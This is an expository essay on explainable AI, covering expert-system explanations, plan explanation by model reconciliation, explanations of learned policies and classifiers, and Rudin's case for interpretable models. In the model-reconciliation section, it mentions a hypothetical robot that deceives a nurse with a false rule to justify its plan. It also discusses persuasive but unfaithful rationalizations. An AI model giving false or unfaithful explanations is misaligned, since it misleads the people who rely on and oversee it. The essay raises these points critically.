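NEOMYCIN chooses its next step by running the metarules, and WHY reports the condition that made a metarule apply. The explanation therefore matches the strategy wherever metarules determine the next step. The explanations had gaps where ordinary code still determined some of the steps, so the team rewrote the functions for asking questions and applying rules as tasks and metarules.

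The answers still don't include the support for the rules. When the program asks about granulomas, small clumps of inflamed tissue, it explains that a history of them makes tuberculosis more likely, but not why. It also can't justify its metarules, a capability Hasling and colleagues left for future work. In their trials, people had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategy.

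NEOMYCIN can explain why it asks a question at a particular point, while XPLAIN can explain why a treatment step makes sense. The captain who wanted to know why he had to secure the perimeter before the assault needed both kinds of explanation.

### A second chain for the reader

XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN both require someone to rebuild the program. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, and so suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. Their alternative was a reconstructed explanation. As Barzilay and colleagues describe it, the expert system stays as it is, and once it has reached a conclusion, a separate program uses its own knowledge of the subject to build a chain of causes from the facts of the case to that conclusion.

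An invented example shows the difference. A program diagnoses damp in houses, and the owner of a bungalow has reported a stain near the top of a wall. Its trace reads:

1. Test for a leaking pipe. The water meter does not move when the taps are off, so reject this.
2. Test for damp rising from the ground. The stain starts two metres up, so reject this.
3. Test for condensation. The stain grows after rain whether or not the windows are open, so reject this.
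4. One cause remains. Conclude that the gutter is blocked.

A reconstructive explainer might tell the owner:

> The gutter is blocked, so rain spills over its edge and runs down the outside of the wall. The water soaks through the brick, which is why the stain is near the top and grows after rain.

Most owners would prefer the reconstructed account, which runs from cause to effect and tells them where to look. But the program had no information about water soaking through brick, and reached its conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. If the water meter is stuck, a leaking pipe is still possible, and only the trace would lead the owner to check the meter.

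### When a departure is acceptable

Supporters of reconstruction can point to experience with MYCIN. According to Barzilay and colleagues, an early lesson was that paraphrasing a program's chain of reasoning does not make it easy to understand.

Human experts also construct explanations after the fact. Clancey observed that doctors often reach a diagnosis through loose associations and only then build a causal argument for it, for example that a patient with pneumonia must have bacteria in his blood because they spread there from the lungs. They do this partly to check that everything fits. A program could do the same, and failing to find a causal path to its conclusion would be a reason to doubt it.

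The explainer starts with the conclusion and searches for a way to reach it, so it can give a plausible but unfaithful account of a decision the system made for a bad reason. Barzilay and colleagues object, more practically, that the explainer has to repeat much of the reasoning the expert system has already done.

One compromise, built into a program that advises software engineers on security, is to give the expert system a second description of its subject. A communication specialist designs this description in terms that people find natural, and the system fills it in while it reasons. For example, the system stores a single relation between a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it does so and whatever would defeat it. The second description records only that the defence prevents the damage. The explanation's wording can then differ from the program's internal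 terms without a separate search for a convincing story. This approach still depends on the specialist choosing terms that don't distort what the program did.

Swartout also considered explanations that deliberately simplify, like the "white lies" teachers tell. The old Digitalis Advisor reduced the dose by a fixed percentage if potassium was below a threshold. The newer version reduced it by an amount that depended on how low the potassium was. Swartout suggested explaining the fixed reduction first, because it is easier to understand, and then using a record of the differences to show how the newer version really worked.

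This simplification is reasonable for a student who wants the general idea. It would mislead a doctor whose patient is just below the threshold, because the doctor would expect the full reduction and the program would make a much smaller one. So whether a simplification is acceptable depends on the decision someone will base on it.

In the damp example, the reconstructed account can reorder the steps and leave out the program's dead ends if they don't affect the result. It can also add the soaking brick as background. But it should mention the meter, because the conclusion depends on it. One more sentence would be enough: "We ruled out a leaking pipe because your water meter did not move." The account also shouldn't present the rain as the main evidence for the gutter when the program used it only to rule out condensation.

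The builders can test the account by changing a fact and running the expert system again, as Debrief did with its simulated pilot. Changing a fact that the account presents as decisive should change the conclusion. If changing any other fact also alters the conclusion, the account should include that fact. The reader should also know that the account is a reconstruction and be able to see the trace. Even then, the account may not be enough for someone contesting a decision, since the Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied".

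### What persuaded the auditors

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, used a theoretical model of argument to define three types of explanation: traces, justifications and explanations of strategy. In a laboratory, twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that performed auditing tasks and provided all three types. Ye and Johnson measured how the auditors' beliefs about its conclusions changed. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification was the most effective type.

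Suppose a system concludes that a company has set aside too little money for unpaid bills. A trace might show that the reserve fell from 4 to 2 per cent of sales and that this triggered a rule. An account of the strategy might be that the system examines the largest estimates first. A justification might be that customers are taking longer to pay than last year, and that late payers are more likely to default. The justification gives an auditor a reason to agree, which she can compare with what she knows about business.

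She would get the same reason if the system were wrong. Perhaps the customers are paying later only because the company agreed to longer terms with its most reliable buyers. The general point about late payers would still be true, and it might lead her to accept a false conclusion.

Justifications can make auditors trust a system more without making them better at telling when it is wrong. In a hypothetical example, a system is right about 80 of 100 audits, and auditors accept 60 per cent of its conclusions, whether right or wrong. They accept 48 correct conclusions and 12 mistaken ones. If justifications raise acceptance to 90 per cent across the board, they accept 72 correct conclusions and 18 mistaken ones, so six more mistakes get through. Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance.

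Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields, people are also least likely to notice that a persuasive justification supports a wrong answer.

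## Explaining plans and learned behaviour

Van Lent and colleagues thought that if Full Spectrum Command had planned its tasks itself, it could have told the captain why he had to secure the perimeter first. A planner starts from a goal and a description of the possible actions, and searches for a sequence that achieves the goal. Like XPLAIN, it has to work out what each step contributes.

Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine to a ward, and a locked door is in the way. It can fetch the key in 3 minutes and pass through the door in 1 minute, or take another corridor in 9 minutes. It goes for the key, and a nurse who sees it heading away from the ward may want to know why.

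### What the key is for

A goal is a fact that the plan has to make true, here that the ward has the medicine. A precondition is a fact that must be true before the robot can take an action, and an effect is a fact that the action changes. The planner might have these actions to choose from:

| Action | Precondition | Effect | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | none | the robot has the key | 3 |
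| Unlock the door | the robot has the key | the door is unlocked | 0 |
| Go through the door | the door is unlocked | the robot is on the ward | 1 |
| Go round | none | the robot is on the ward | 9 |
| Hand over the medicine | the robot is on the ward | the ward has the medicine | 0 |

A causal link connects an action to a later action that needs its effect, provided that nothing in between undoes that effect. A program can answer "Why does the robot fetch the key?" by following the links forward. The robot needs the key to unlock the door, needs the door unlocked to reach the ward, and has to be on the ward to deliver the medicine.

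*Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) turns such chains into formal proofs. In this system, a step is necessary if it achieves part of the goal, supplies a precondition of another necessary step, or belongs to a larger task that the plan requires. In the paper's example, a phone plans how to send someone a photo. The user has to open the album to select the picture, and has to select the picture to press "send by e-mail", which is part of the task of sending it. The prototype found such proofs within a few seconds. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation*, a tool based on this work, translates them into English or German.

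The proofs are correct relative to the planner, so a planner whose map showed the wrong door would produce an equally valid proof. "Necessary" also means necessary only to this plan. The robot could have delivered the medicine without the key by taking another route.

*Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, by Lindner and Olz, describes how to recover causal links from a finished plan, even if the planner did not store them. The method takes each precondition and searches backwards for the last action that made it true. The paper also shows how the links can mislead. For example, a robot might have to serve a cola and make sure there is always one in the fridge. It serves the only cola, then refills the fridge. Refilling requires an empty space, which serving the cola created, so there is a causal link between the two actions. The usual way of putting such a link into words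 gives the absurd explanation that the robot served the cola in order to refill the fridge.

Lindner and Olz therefore separate facts that make an action possible from facts that make it necessary. A fact makes an action necessary if, had the fact been false at that moment, the robot could have skipped the action and still reached the goal with some or all of the remaining steps. By this test, the locked door makes it necessary to fetch the key. But no action in the table requires the door to be locked, so the locked door doesn't appear in any causal link. The nurse can learn from the chain of links what the key is for, but not why the robot needs one today.

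### Why not go round?

The causal links also can't explain why the robot didn't take the other corridor, because the plan contains nothing about that corridor. To find out, someone has to add the requirement that the robot go round, then run the planner again. The new plan takes 9 minutes and the original takes 4, so the planner chose the original because it was faster.

The explanation is only as accurate as the planner's figures. If the hospital reopened a corridor last week and the way round now takes 3 minutes, the robot has chosen the slower route. A nurse who is told that the way round takes 9 minutes can object, but she can't check an explanation that says only "this is the fastest route". Many planners also stop at a good plan without proving that it is the best, so forcing an alternative sometimes produces a better one.

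Recent tests of contrastive explanations have been fairly encouraging. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) covers agents whose programs explicitly represent beliefs, desires and intentions. Contrastive explanations were much shorter than full ones, and their median length did not grow as the full explanations got longer. Readers reported more trust in the system, better understanding and more confidence that it was correct. These are all self-reports, and more confidence is an improvement only if the system is correct. The paper recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind, and warns that poor or overlong explanations may reduce trust.

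Short explanations still take effort to read. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervised a system that steers a ship away from collisions, and compared its proposed manoeuvre with alternatives. They generally found the comparisons helpful but also reported a higher workload. One participant thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved, though this was an opinion, not a measurement.

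### The one fact that differs

Now suppose the nurse believes that the door is unlocked. She expects the robot to reach the ward in 1 minute, so hearing that the way round takes 9 minutes doesn't help her. The shortest useful explanation is "The door is locked."

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give a method for finding such facts. They criticise earlier explanations of plans as a "soliloquy", because the planner justified its plan using only its own model of the situation, the goal and the actions. Users often have a different model, and model reconciliation looks for the differences that matter.

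Let R be the robot's model, H the user's model and π the robot's plan. C(π, R) is the cost of the plan according to R, here in minutes, and B(R) is the cost of the best plan according to R. The robot's plan needs explaining when it is the best plan in R but not in H:

C(π, R) = B(R), but C(π, H) > B(H)

In the robot's model, its plan takes 4 minutes and no other plan is quicker. In the nurse's model, the same plan takes 4 minutes but the best plan takes 1. An explanation is a set of changes that turn H into a new model H′, where every change makes H agree with R on some point. It is complete if the robot's plan is the best one in the new model:

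C(π, H′) = B(H′)

When the nurse learns that the door is locked, both sides equal 4. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes to the user's model that makes the two sides equal. To find one, a program tries single changes to that model, then pairs and so on, and works out the best plan each time.

The smallest explanation may stop working when the person learns more. Suppose the nurse also thinks fetching the key takes 10 minutes and going round takes 15. Once she knows the door is locked, the robot's plan looks best to her, at 11 minutes against 15. Then a colleague mentions that going round takes only 9 minutes, and the robot's plan looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues define a longer kind of explanation that still holds after any further corrections. Here it would contain two facts, that the door is locked and that fetching the key takes 3 minutes.

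How much a minimal explanation leaves out depends on the problem. In block-stacking tests, the models differed in ten ways, but explanations needed only two or three changes. In delivery problems with five differences, they needed four or five. The search can be slow, because ten differences allow 2^10 = 1,024 sets of changes. One of the block problems took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A version that needs less computation replaces the search for the best plan with simple checks, such as whether every action supplies at least one causal link. In two of the four delivery problems, it stopped at three changes when a complete explanation needed five.

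Every change has to agree with the robot's model, and Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner without this restriction could deceive people. For example, the robot could falsely tell the nurse that hospital rules forbid it to pass any door without a key. This explanation would satisfy the equation, and she would find the plan just as sensible.

The method assumes that the robot already has the user's model, and that the user can plan as well as the robot. A nurse can compare three routes in her head, but not the possible orders of 60 deliveries. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, acknowledges that people aren't perfectly rational, but reports that the method has produced useful explanations in many scenarios. For users who can't plan as well as the robot, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) simplify the model before explaining anything. Their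 example is a robotic chef that has to explain why it cannot bake a cake.

### A test with rescue maps

In a second paper titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), the team tested model reconciliation on people. The setting was an imaginary disaster in which a robot inside a damaged building had an accurate map and its commander outside had an old one.

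In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve participants only had to show that each route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. Participants were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes on why other routes were blocked or less efficient, the kind of answer a forced alternative provides.

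In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route on their old map and had to judge whether it was the best possible or merely one that worked. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked usually judged correctly, and most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

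The study had no group without explanations, so it isn't clear how much the explanations contributed. Whenever participants received a complete explanation, the right answer was that the route was the best, so anyone who simply trusted the robot would have done well on those maps. Some partial explanations proved only that a route would work, and according to the paper, participants generally judged those correctly too, which suggests that they weren't all guessing.

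A robot could avoid explaining itself by choosing whatever route the commander expects. In this test, such routes cost 16 on average. The robot's best routes cost 5.5 on average but needed about two and a half corrections to explain. Participants paid for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best on their own map. The paper attributes this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route by eye.

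### A policy without goals or links

Many robots and game-playing programs learn by reinforcement learning and have no list of actions with preconditions and effects. The program tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually settles on a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation.

Suppose the hospital robot learned its route this way, earning 100 points for a delivery and losing 1 for each minute. After thousands of attempts, its network may give a value of 96 to heading for the key cupboard and 91 to going round. These numbers determine what the robot does, but they don't include the fact that a key opens a door, so printing them for the user is a poor explanation. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports that people find raw rewards and costs overwhelming and unintuitive when the policy is complex.

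In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explained the behaviour of an agent that had learned to play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. A person first supplies the missing causal links by drawing a graph of what affects what. For example, supply depots and barracks affect how many units the agent has, and its units affect how many enemy units and buildings it destroys. During training, the program learns equations that estimate the size of each effect.

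To answer "Why build a supply depot?", the program follows the graph from the action to the rewards and reports the two ends of the chain. A user might also ask why the agent didn't build barracks instead. The program then does the following:

1. It traces the chain from supply depots to destroyed units and buildings.
2. It traces the chain from barracks to the same rewards.
3. It uses the equations to estimate the best values for the current situation. The agent has one depot and should have three. It has two barracks, which is already the right number.
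4. It reports the difference. The agent built a depot because it needed more depots, and its goal was to destroy more units and buildings.

The answer leaves out how depots help to destroy anything. Someone who doesn't know that depots allow a player to have more units will miss the middle step of the reasoning.

To find out whether the explanations helped, Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people into four equal groups. Each person watched five short clips of the agent playing. Those in three of the groups could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next move, scoring 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for "I don't know":

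| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the group that heard only about relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version's lead over no explanation could have been due to chance (p = 0.097). Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so everyone found the task hard, and the best explanations added little more than one correct prediction in eight. They had no significant effect on trust.

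The graph describes how the game works, not how the agent's network chooses. Madumal and colleagues tested it by using the equations to predict the agent's moves. The predictions were right up to 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft, but at most 56.9 per cent of the time for a simulated walking robot. High accuracy is reassuring, but identical choices can come from different reasoning, as the two route programs showed. Suppose the hospital robot also earned points for a full battery, and there was a charger beside the key cupboard. It might have learned to go there to charge and to pick up the key while it waited. If the person who drew the graph left out the battery, the explanation would still be that the robot went there so that it could open the door.

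### What a person would have said

In *Rationalization* (2017), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues describe a program that explains an agent's move as a human player might have explained it, without trying to describe the agent's own process. They acknowledge that the explanation need not reflect how the agent decided, but argue that people also invent reasons for their own behaviour and that listeners still learn something from those reasons. The method is fast enough to use during play, and the explanations can be understood without technical knowledge.

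One team used *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. Twelve people thought aloud while playing, producing 225 moves paired with remarks. The team wrote a grammar that produced similar remarks for any move, then trained a neural network of the kind used for translation to turn the state of the game and the move into a sentence. On three maps, 69 to 80 per cent of the network's sentences matched the rule the grammar would have applied. Always choosing the most common rule was right 17 to 20 per cent of the time. The test checked whether each sentence suited the situation, but not whether it gave the agent's reason for the move.

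Fifty-three adults then watched three robots make identical moves. One gave the generated explanations, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. Participants ranked the explaining robot highest for satisfaction, and one said it felt like a friend. Neither of the other robots gave reasons, so the result doesn't show that people prefer an invented reason to a faithful one.

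In the follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained the network on more than 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 players. A group of 128 people rated the network's explanations above randomly chosen human ones but below the best human ones. The moves in this study came from human players, so it could not test whether the explanations matched an agent's reasoning.

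The team also compared two versions of the network. One received only the 7-by-7 area around the frog, which is enough for a learning agent to play well. The other received the whole board, so it produced more detailed explanations that appeared to look further ahead. Of 65 new participants, 48 said the detailed style gave them more confidence in the agent and 15 chose the shorter one. But if the agent sees only the area around the frog, the detailed style is more likely to mention something the agent had no information about, such as a log outside that area.

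The network's input is the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left, so two agents that made the same move in the same situation for different reasons would get the same explanation. A version trained on data from hospital porters would generate the explanation that the robot was fetching the key because the door was locked, whether the robot was going for the key or the charger.

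People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to what helps them. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested a new kind of summary of how several learning agents divide up their work. The 20 participants answered questions about the agents' coordination better with the new summaries than with an older kind, but showed only a limited preference for the new ones. The paper suggests that the older format, which resembled a flowchart, may have been more familiar.

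*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* describes another approach, in which people learn a policy from demonstrations that gradually become harder. They are tested between demonstrations and may be shown more if they answer wrongly. The nurse might see the robot fetch the key when the door is locked and go round when the key is missing. She could then predict its route on most days without anyone writing down a reason. But to learn about the charger, she would also have to see what the robot does when the door is already unlocked.

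## Deriving a chain from a model that does not reason in steps

The hospital robot acted one step at a time. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse", may instead take in all the facts at once and produce an answer through thousands of multiplications and additions, none of which a person would recognise as an inference. It has no rules to print or plan to trace, so anyone who wants a chain of reasoning has to derive one.

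### A path with steps that make no difference

Decision trees seem to avoid this problem. A decision tree tests one fact at a time, and each result determines the next test. Programs can learn such trees from past cases. An invented tree for loans might work like this, where "arrears" are overdue payments:

- Is the applicant in arrears?
  - No. Is the debt high? If so, refuse. If not, approve.
  - Yes. Is the applicant jobless?
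    - Yes. Refuse.
    - No. Is the debt high? If so, refuse. If not, approve.

An applicant with arrears, a job and high debt gets the path "in arrears, not jobless, high debt, so refuse". This accurately records three tests, but high debt alone is enough for a refusal. Without arrears, the program would go straight to her debt and refuse her anyway. Because the path reads like a chain of reasoning, she might well conclude, wrongly, that she could get the loan by paying off her arrears.

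### Computing a sufficient reason

High debt is therefore a sufficient reason for this refusal. To define the term formally, let v be the list of facts about the applicant and c the decision that the classifier κ makes about her. A set S of her facts is sufficient if every possible applicant x who shares those facts gets the same decision:

for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c

S is a sufficient reason if it also contains nothing unnecessary, so that removing any single fact breaks the guarantee. Testing the removal of one fact at a time is enough. If a smaller subset of S were sufficient, adding facts back to it would not break the guarantee, so it would also be possible to remove just one fact from S without breaking it.

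Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, describe a way to compute sufficient reasons that works by hand on a small tree. List every path that leads to a different decision, and note which of the applicant's facts block it:

| Path to approval | Her facts that block it |
|---|---|
| No arrears, debt not high | arrears, high debt |
| Arrears, has a job, debt not high | high debt |

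A sufficient reason must include at least one fact from every row, or someone who shares the reason could still follow one of these paths. It must also include no more facts than it needs to cover every row. Here the only sufficient reason is high debt.

Now suppose she loses her job. The second row then contains joblessness as well as high debt, and there are two ways to cover both rows: high debt alone, or arrears and joblessness together. Her path through the tree ends in refusal at the check for joblessness, so it doesn't include her debt. If she relied on that path and only found another job, the program would refuse her again. To be approved, she has to remove both reasons for refusal by reducing her debt and either finding a job or clearing her arrears.

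Nothing in the definition requires a tree. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) applied the same idea to a classifier that works with probabilities. For one rejected student, a poor entrance exam and poor grades were sufficient, so the other two facts in the file made no difference. (The 2018 paper's name for this was "PI-explanation", and others write "abductive explanation". *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) treats all three terms as equivalent.)

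Sufficient reasons can also expose discrimination. In an admissions example in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020), the classifier admits Robin, and the decision has five sufficient reasons. Only some of them include a protected feature, which is a fact such as race that should not affect the decision. The decision is not biased, because it would stand without that fact. But the fact's presence in some of the reasons shows that the classifier will make a biased decision about somebody else. All four sufficient reasons for the decision about another applicant, Scott, include a protected feature, so that decision is biased.

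*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) proves that every decision has at least one sufficient reason, but a decision may have too many to list. Suppose a program refuses any applicant who shows at least 10 of 20 warning signs. If an applicant shows all 20, any 10 of them form a sufficient reason. That makes 184,756 reasons, and somebody has to choose which to show her.

The definition also covers applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 15 years. A reason may therefore include a fact that is needed only to cover such applicants. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) shows that excluding impossible cases never makes the shortest reason longer and sometimes makes it shorter.

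A sufficient reason is a chain with only a premise and a conclusion. It does not show how the program works. The two route programs in the motorway example would have the same sufficient reasons, because they always choose the same turn.

### How often tree paths contain unnecessary facts

Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if it contains facts that a sufficient reason could leave out. They trained decision trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI and the older ITI. On average, 32.1 per cent of paths were redundant in the Interpretable AI trees, which were limited to six tests per path, and 46.9 per cent in the ITI trees. In the Interpretable AI tree for a lending dataset, 73 per cent of the paths were redundant, and on average a quarter of the facts on those paths were unnecessary.

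Long paths can be much more redundant. One path in a tree for thyroid disease had a length of 40, although five or six facts were enough to determine the diagnosis. The team's earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), found that redundant paths covered 98 per cent of all possible inputs in ITI's tree for detecting spam. That figure counts every combination of inputs equally, including combinations that no real e-mail has, so the share of real e-mails with a redundant path could be quite different.

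Building the smallest possible tree, the usual remedy, does not remove all redundancy. Testing debt first makes the loan tree smaller and cuts our applicant's path to the one fact that matters, but two of the four paths are still redundant. One leads to refusal for people with low debt, arrears and no job, even though their low debt is irrelevant. Izza and colleagues found that 55 to 75 per cent of paths were redundant in published trees that researchers had optimised for size. One tree for predicting reoffending tests whether a 20-year-old with two prior offences also committed juvenile crimes, although his age and prior offences are enough to determine the prediction.

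Some rules make unnecessary tests unavoidable. If a program refuses anyone who shows at least one of ten warning signs, any decision tree for that rule has to test the signs one after another. Someone who shows only the last sign tested gets a path of ten tests, nine of which are not needed to explain the refusal.

Izza and colleagues seem too harsh in concluding that decision trees should not count as interpretable, at least if interpretability means short explanations. An unnecessary fact on a path is still true, and their algorithms removed the redundancy from most trees in a fraction of a second. A lender could remove it the same way before sending the letter.

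### A simple model that imitates a complex one

If a model does not reason in steps, one option is to train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one and whose steps people can read. An analyst runs the original model on many cases, records its decisions, and trains a small decision tree to predict them. She then measures the surrogate's fidelity, which is how often the two models agree on new cases.

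A high figure can be misleading. Suppose the two models agree on 940 of 1,000 loan applications:

| | Surrogate refuses | Surrogate approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Original approves | 20 | 900 | 920 |

The surrogate agrees with the original model on 940 of 1,000 cases, a fidelity of 94 per cent. A surrogate that approved everyone would agree on 920, so the learned tests add only two percentage points. The 80 people whom the original refuses are the most likely to ask for an explanation, and often have a legal right to one. For half of them, the surrogate's path leads to an approval. An analyst should therefore report agreement separately for each decision, and should not show anyone a path that ends in a different decision from the original's.

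For the other 40 refused applicants, the two models agree on the result but may have used different facts. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of predicting whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most models for this use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well with a rule based on race. The resulting explanation, "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", would be false.

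Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. COMPAS could be unfair even if Rudin is right, because a program that never uses race can still produce worse results for black defendants.

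Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, give each input a score for a single decision. LIME makes many small changes to the case, records how the model responds and fits a simple weighted sum as a surrogate for the model's behaviour near that case. SHAP introduces the facts in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output. When SHAP compares a loan-tree applicant who has arrears, no job and high debt with someone who has none of these problems, it scores high debt 4/6 and arrears and joblessness 1/6 each. These scores don't show that high debt is enough by itself, or that arrears and joblessness count only in combination. A program that added four points for high debt and one for each of the others, and reported the total out of six, would get identical scores, so the scores don't amount to a chain of reasoning.

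### Reasons that attack and support one another

People often combine reasons by arguing. For example, an applicant objects to a loan refusal, the lender answers, and the applicant produces a document that undermines the answer. Computational argumentation represents such an exchange as a graph. *Clash of the Explainers* (2023) uses Phan Minh Dung's framework, in which the graph records only which arguments attack which others. Some later frameworks also record support. *Argumentative XAI* (2021), a survey, says this field has many explanation methods partly because it has many frameworks.

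Consider the woman whose lender still counted a car loan that she had repaid:

| Argument | Attacks | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| A. Her debt payments take 45 per cent of her income, so refuse her. | B | |
| B. She has missed no payments in two years, so approve her. | A | |
| C. She has repaid the car loan, so the 45 per cent is wrong. | A | |
| D. The credit bureau's record from January lists the loan as open. | C | |
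| E. A closing statement from April shows that she repaid the loan. | D | C |

A cautious way to solve the graph is to accept an argument only after rejecting everything that attacks it and, if it has supporters, accepting at least one of them. An argument is rejected if an accepted argument attacks it or if it loses all its support.

1. Nothing attacks E, so accept it.
2. E attacks D, so reject D.
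3. D was the only argument against C, and E supports C, so accept C.
4. C attacks A, so reject A.
5. A was the only argument against B, so accept B and approve the loan.

Without the closing statement, D would stand and C would fail. A and B would then attack each other, with nothing else to decide between them. The cautious rules leave the case open, while more permissive rules allow A or B, but not both. The system's designer has to choose the rules, and that choice could determine whether she gets the loan.

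If a program makes its decisions by solving a graph of arguments and objections, that graph is its chain of reasoning. The survey *Teach Me How to Improve My Argumentation Skills* (2023) distinguishes these programs from methods that use arguments to explain a model that does not use arguments itself. A graph built afterwards to explain a neural network needs the same checks as any other reconstructed explanation.

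*Clash of the Explainers* instead uses argumentation to choose between several explanations of the same result. The explanation it chooses may suit the user best but still be unfaithful to the model.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, people should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She defines an interpretable model as one whose form is restricted so that people can follow it, such as a short list of rules. The model itself serves as the explanation, so the explanation is faithful.

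Her argument depends on the premise that this usually reduces accuracy only slightly. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, she writes, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, but a machine-learned list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, but understanding the results let the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. She criticises DARPA's call for proposals for illustrating the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with a chart that was not based on any data.

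Interpretable models may not always match opaque ones in accuracy. Reoffending may be hard for any model to predict, in which case similar results there tell us little about fields where the data contain more predictive information. Small differences can also matter. If a screening programme tests a million people, one percentage point of accuracy affects 10,000 of them. Rudin allows that some high-stakes decisions might require an opaque model but says she has not yet found one. A hospital could settle the question for its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing them.

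Rudin's next premise is that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model everywhere, we could use it in place of the model. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is incorrect, and the user does not know which. This is a strong objection to surrogates, which try to reproduce all of a model's decisions. It does not apply to sufficient reasons, because a statement such as "High debt alone guarantees this refusal" can be exactly true of a model without being a substitute for it.

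Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier. For a photo of a Siberian husky, the map for the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first map might think the classifier had sensibly relied on the dog's face.

Rudin's remaining premises concern the people who use the model. A judge may need to combine its result with information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A complicated model also creates more opportunities for error. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 2 per cent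 for a form with two entries. One reply is that a company could deal with both problems by disclosing the inputs to an opaque model or collecting them automatically, without making the model readable.

Images are the hardest case for Rudin. An applicant can understand a rule about overdue payments, but even a short list of rules is meaningless to people if the rules are about the brightness of individual pixels. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images and that deep learning has brought major gains there. She argues that designers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy, and that models for complex subjects can reason by comparing cases. A classifier might say that a bird is a sparrow because its head resembles the heads of known sparrows. This gives people a step they can check. But if a neural network judges the resemblance, that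 judgment is still opaque, and a user may not know whether the network matched the beak or the background.

An interpretable model needs a justification, as MYCIN's rules did. From three rules about age and past crimes, a defendant can see exactly how the program made its prediction, but not why it is fair to count his age against him.

Rudin's main worry about adoption is that companies charging for each prediction would lose their income if anyone could write the model on a card. She sees no solution except policy.

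### The cost of exact explanations

Sufficient reasons avoid Rudin's objection about accuracy only if someone can compute them. This is easy for decision trees, because a tree already lists every path to a different decision. In every dataset Izza and colleagues reported, finding one sufficient reason took less than a fifth of a second on an ordinary laptop. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is much harder, even for trees.

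A neural network comes with no such list. To show that an input is unnecessary, a program has to prove that no combination of values for the free inputs would change the answer. With 15 free yes-or-no inputs, it could try all 32,768 combinations. A small photo of 32 by 32 has 1,024 pixels, each with many possible colours, which makes too many combinations to try. The program instead uses a verifier, a tool that searches for a proof or a counterexample.

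*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the procedure. It starts with all the inputs, which together always guarantee the answer, then removes them one at a time. After each removal, it uses the verifier to check whether the remaining inputs still guarantee the answer, and puts the removed input back if they don't. A photo with 1,024 pixels needs 1,024 of these checks, any of which may take a long time on a large network.

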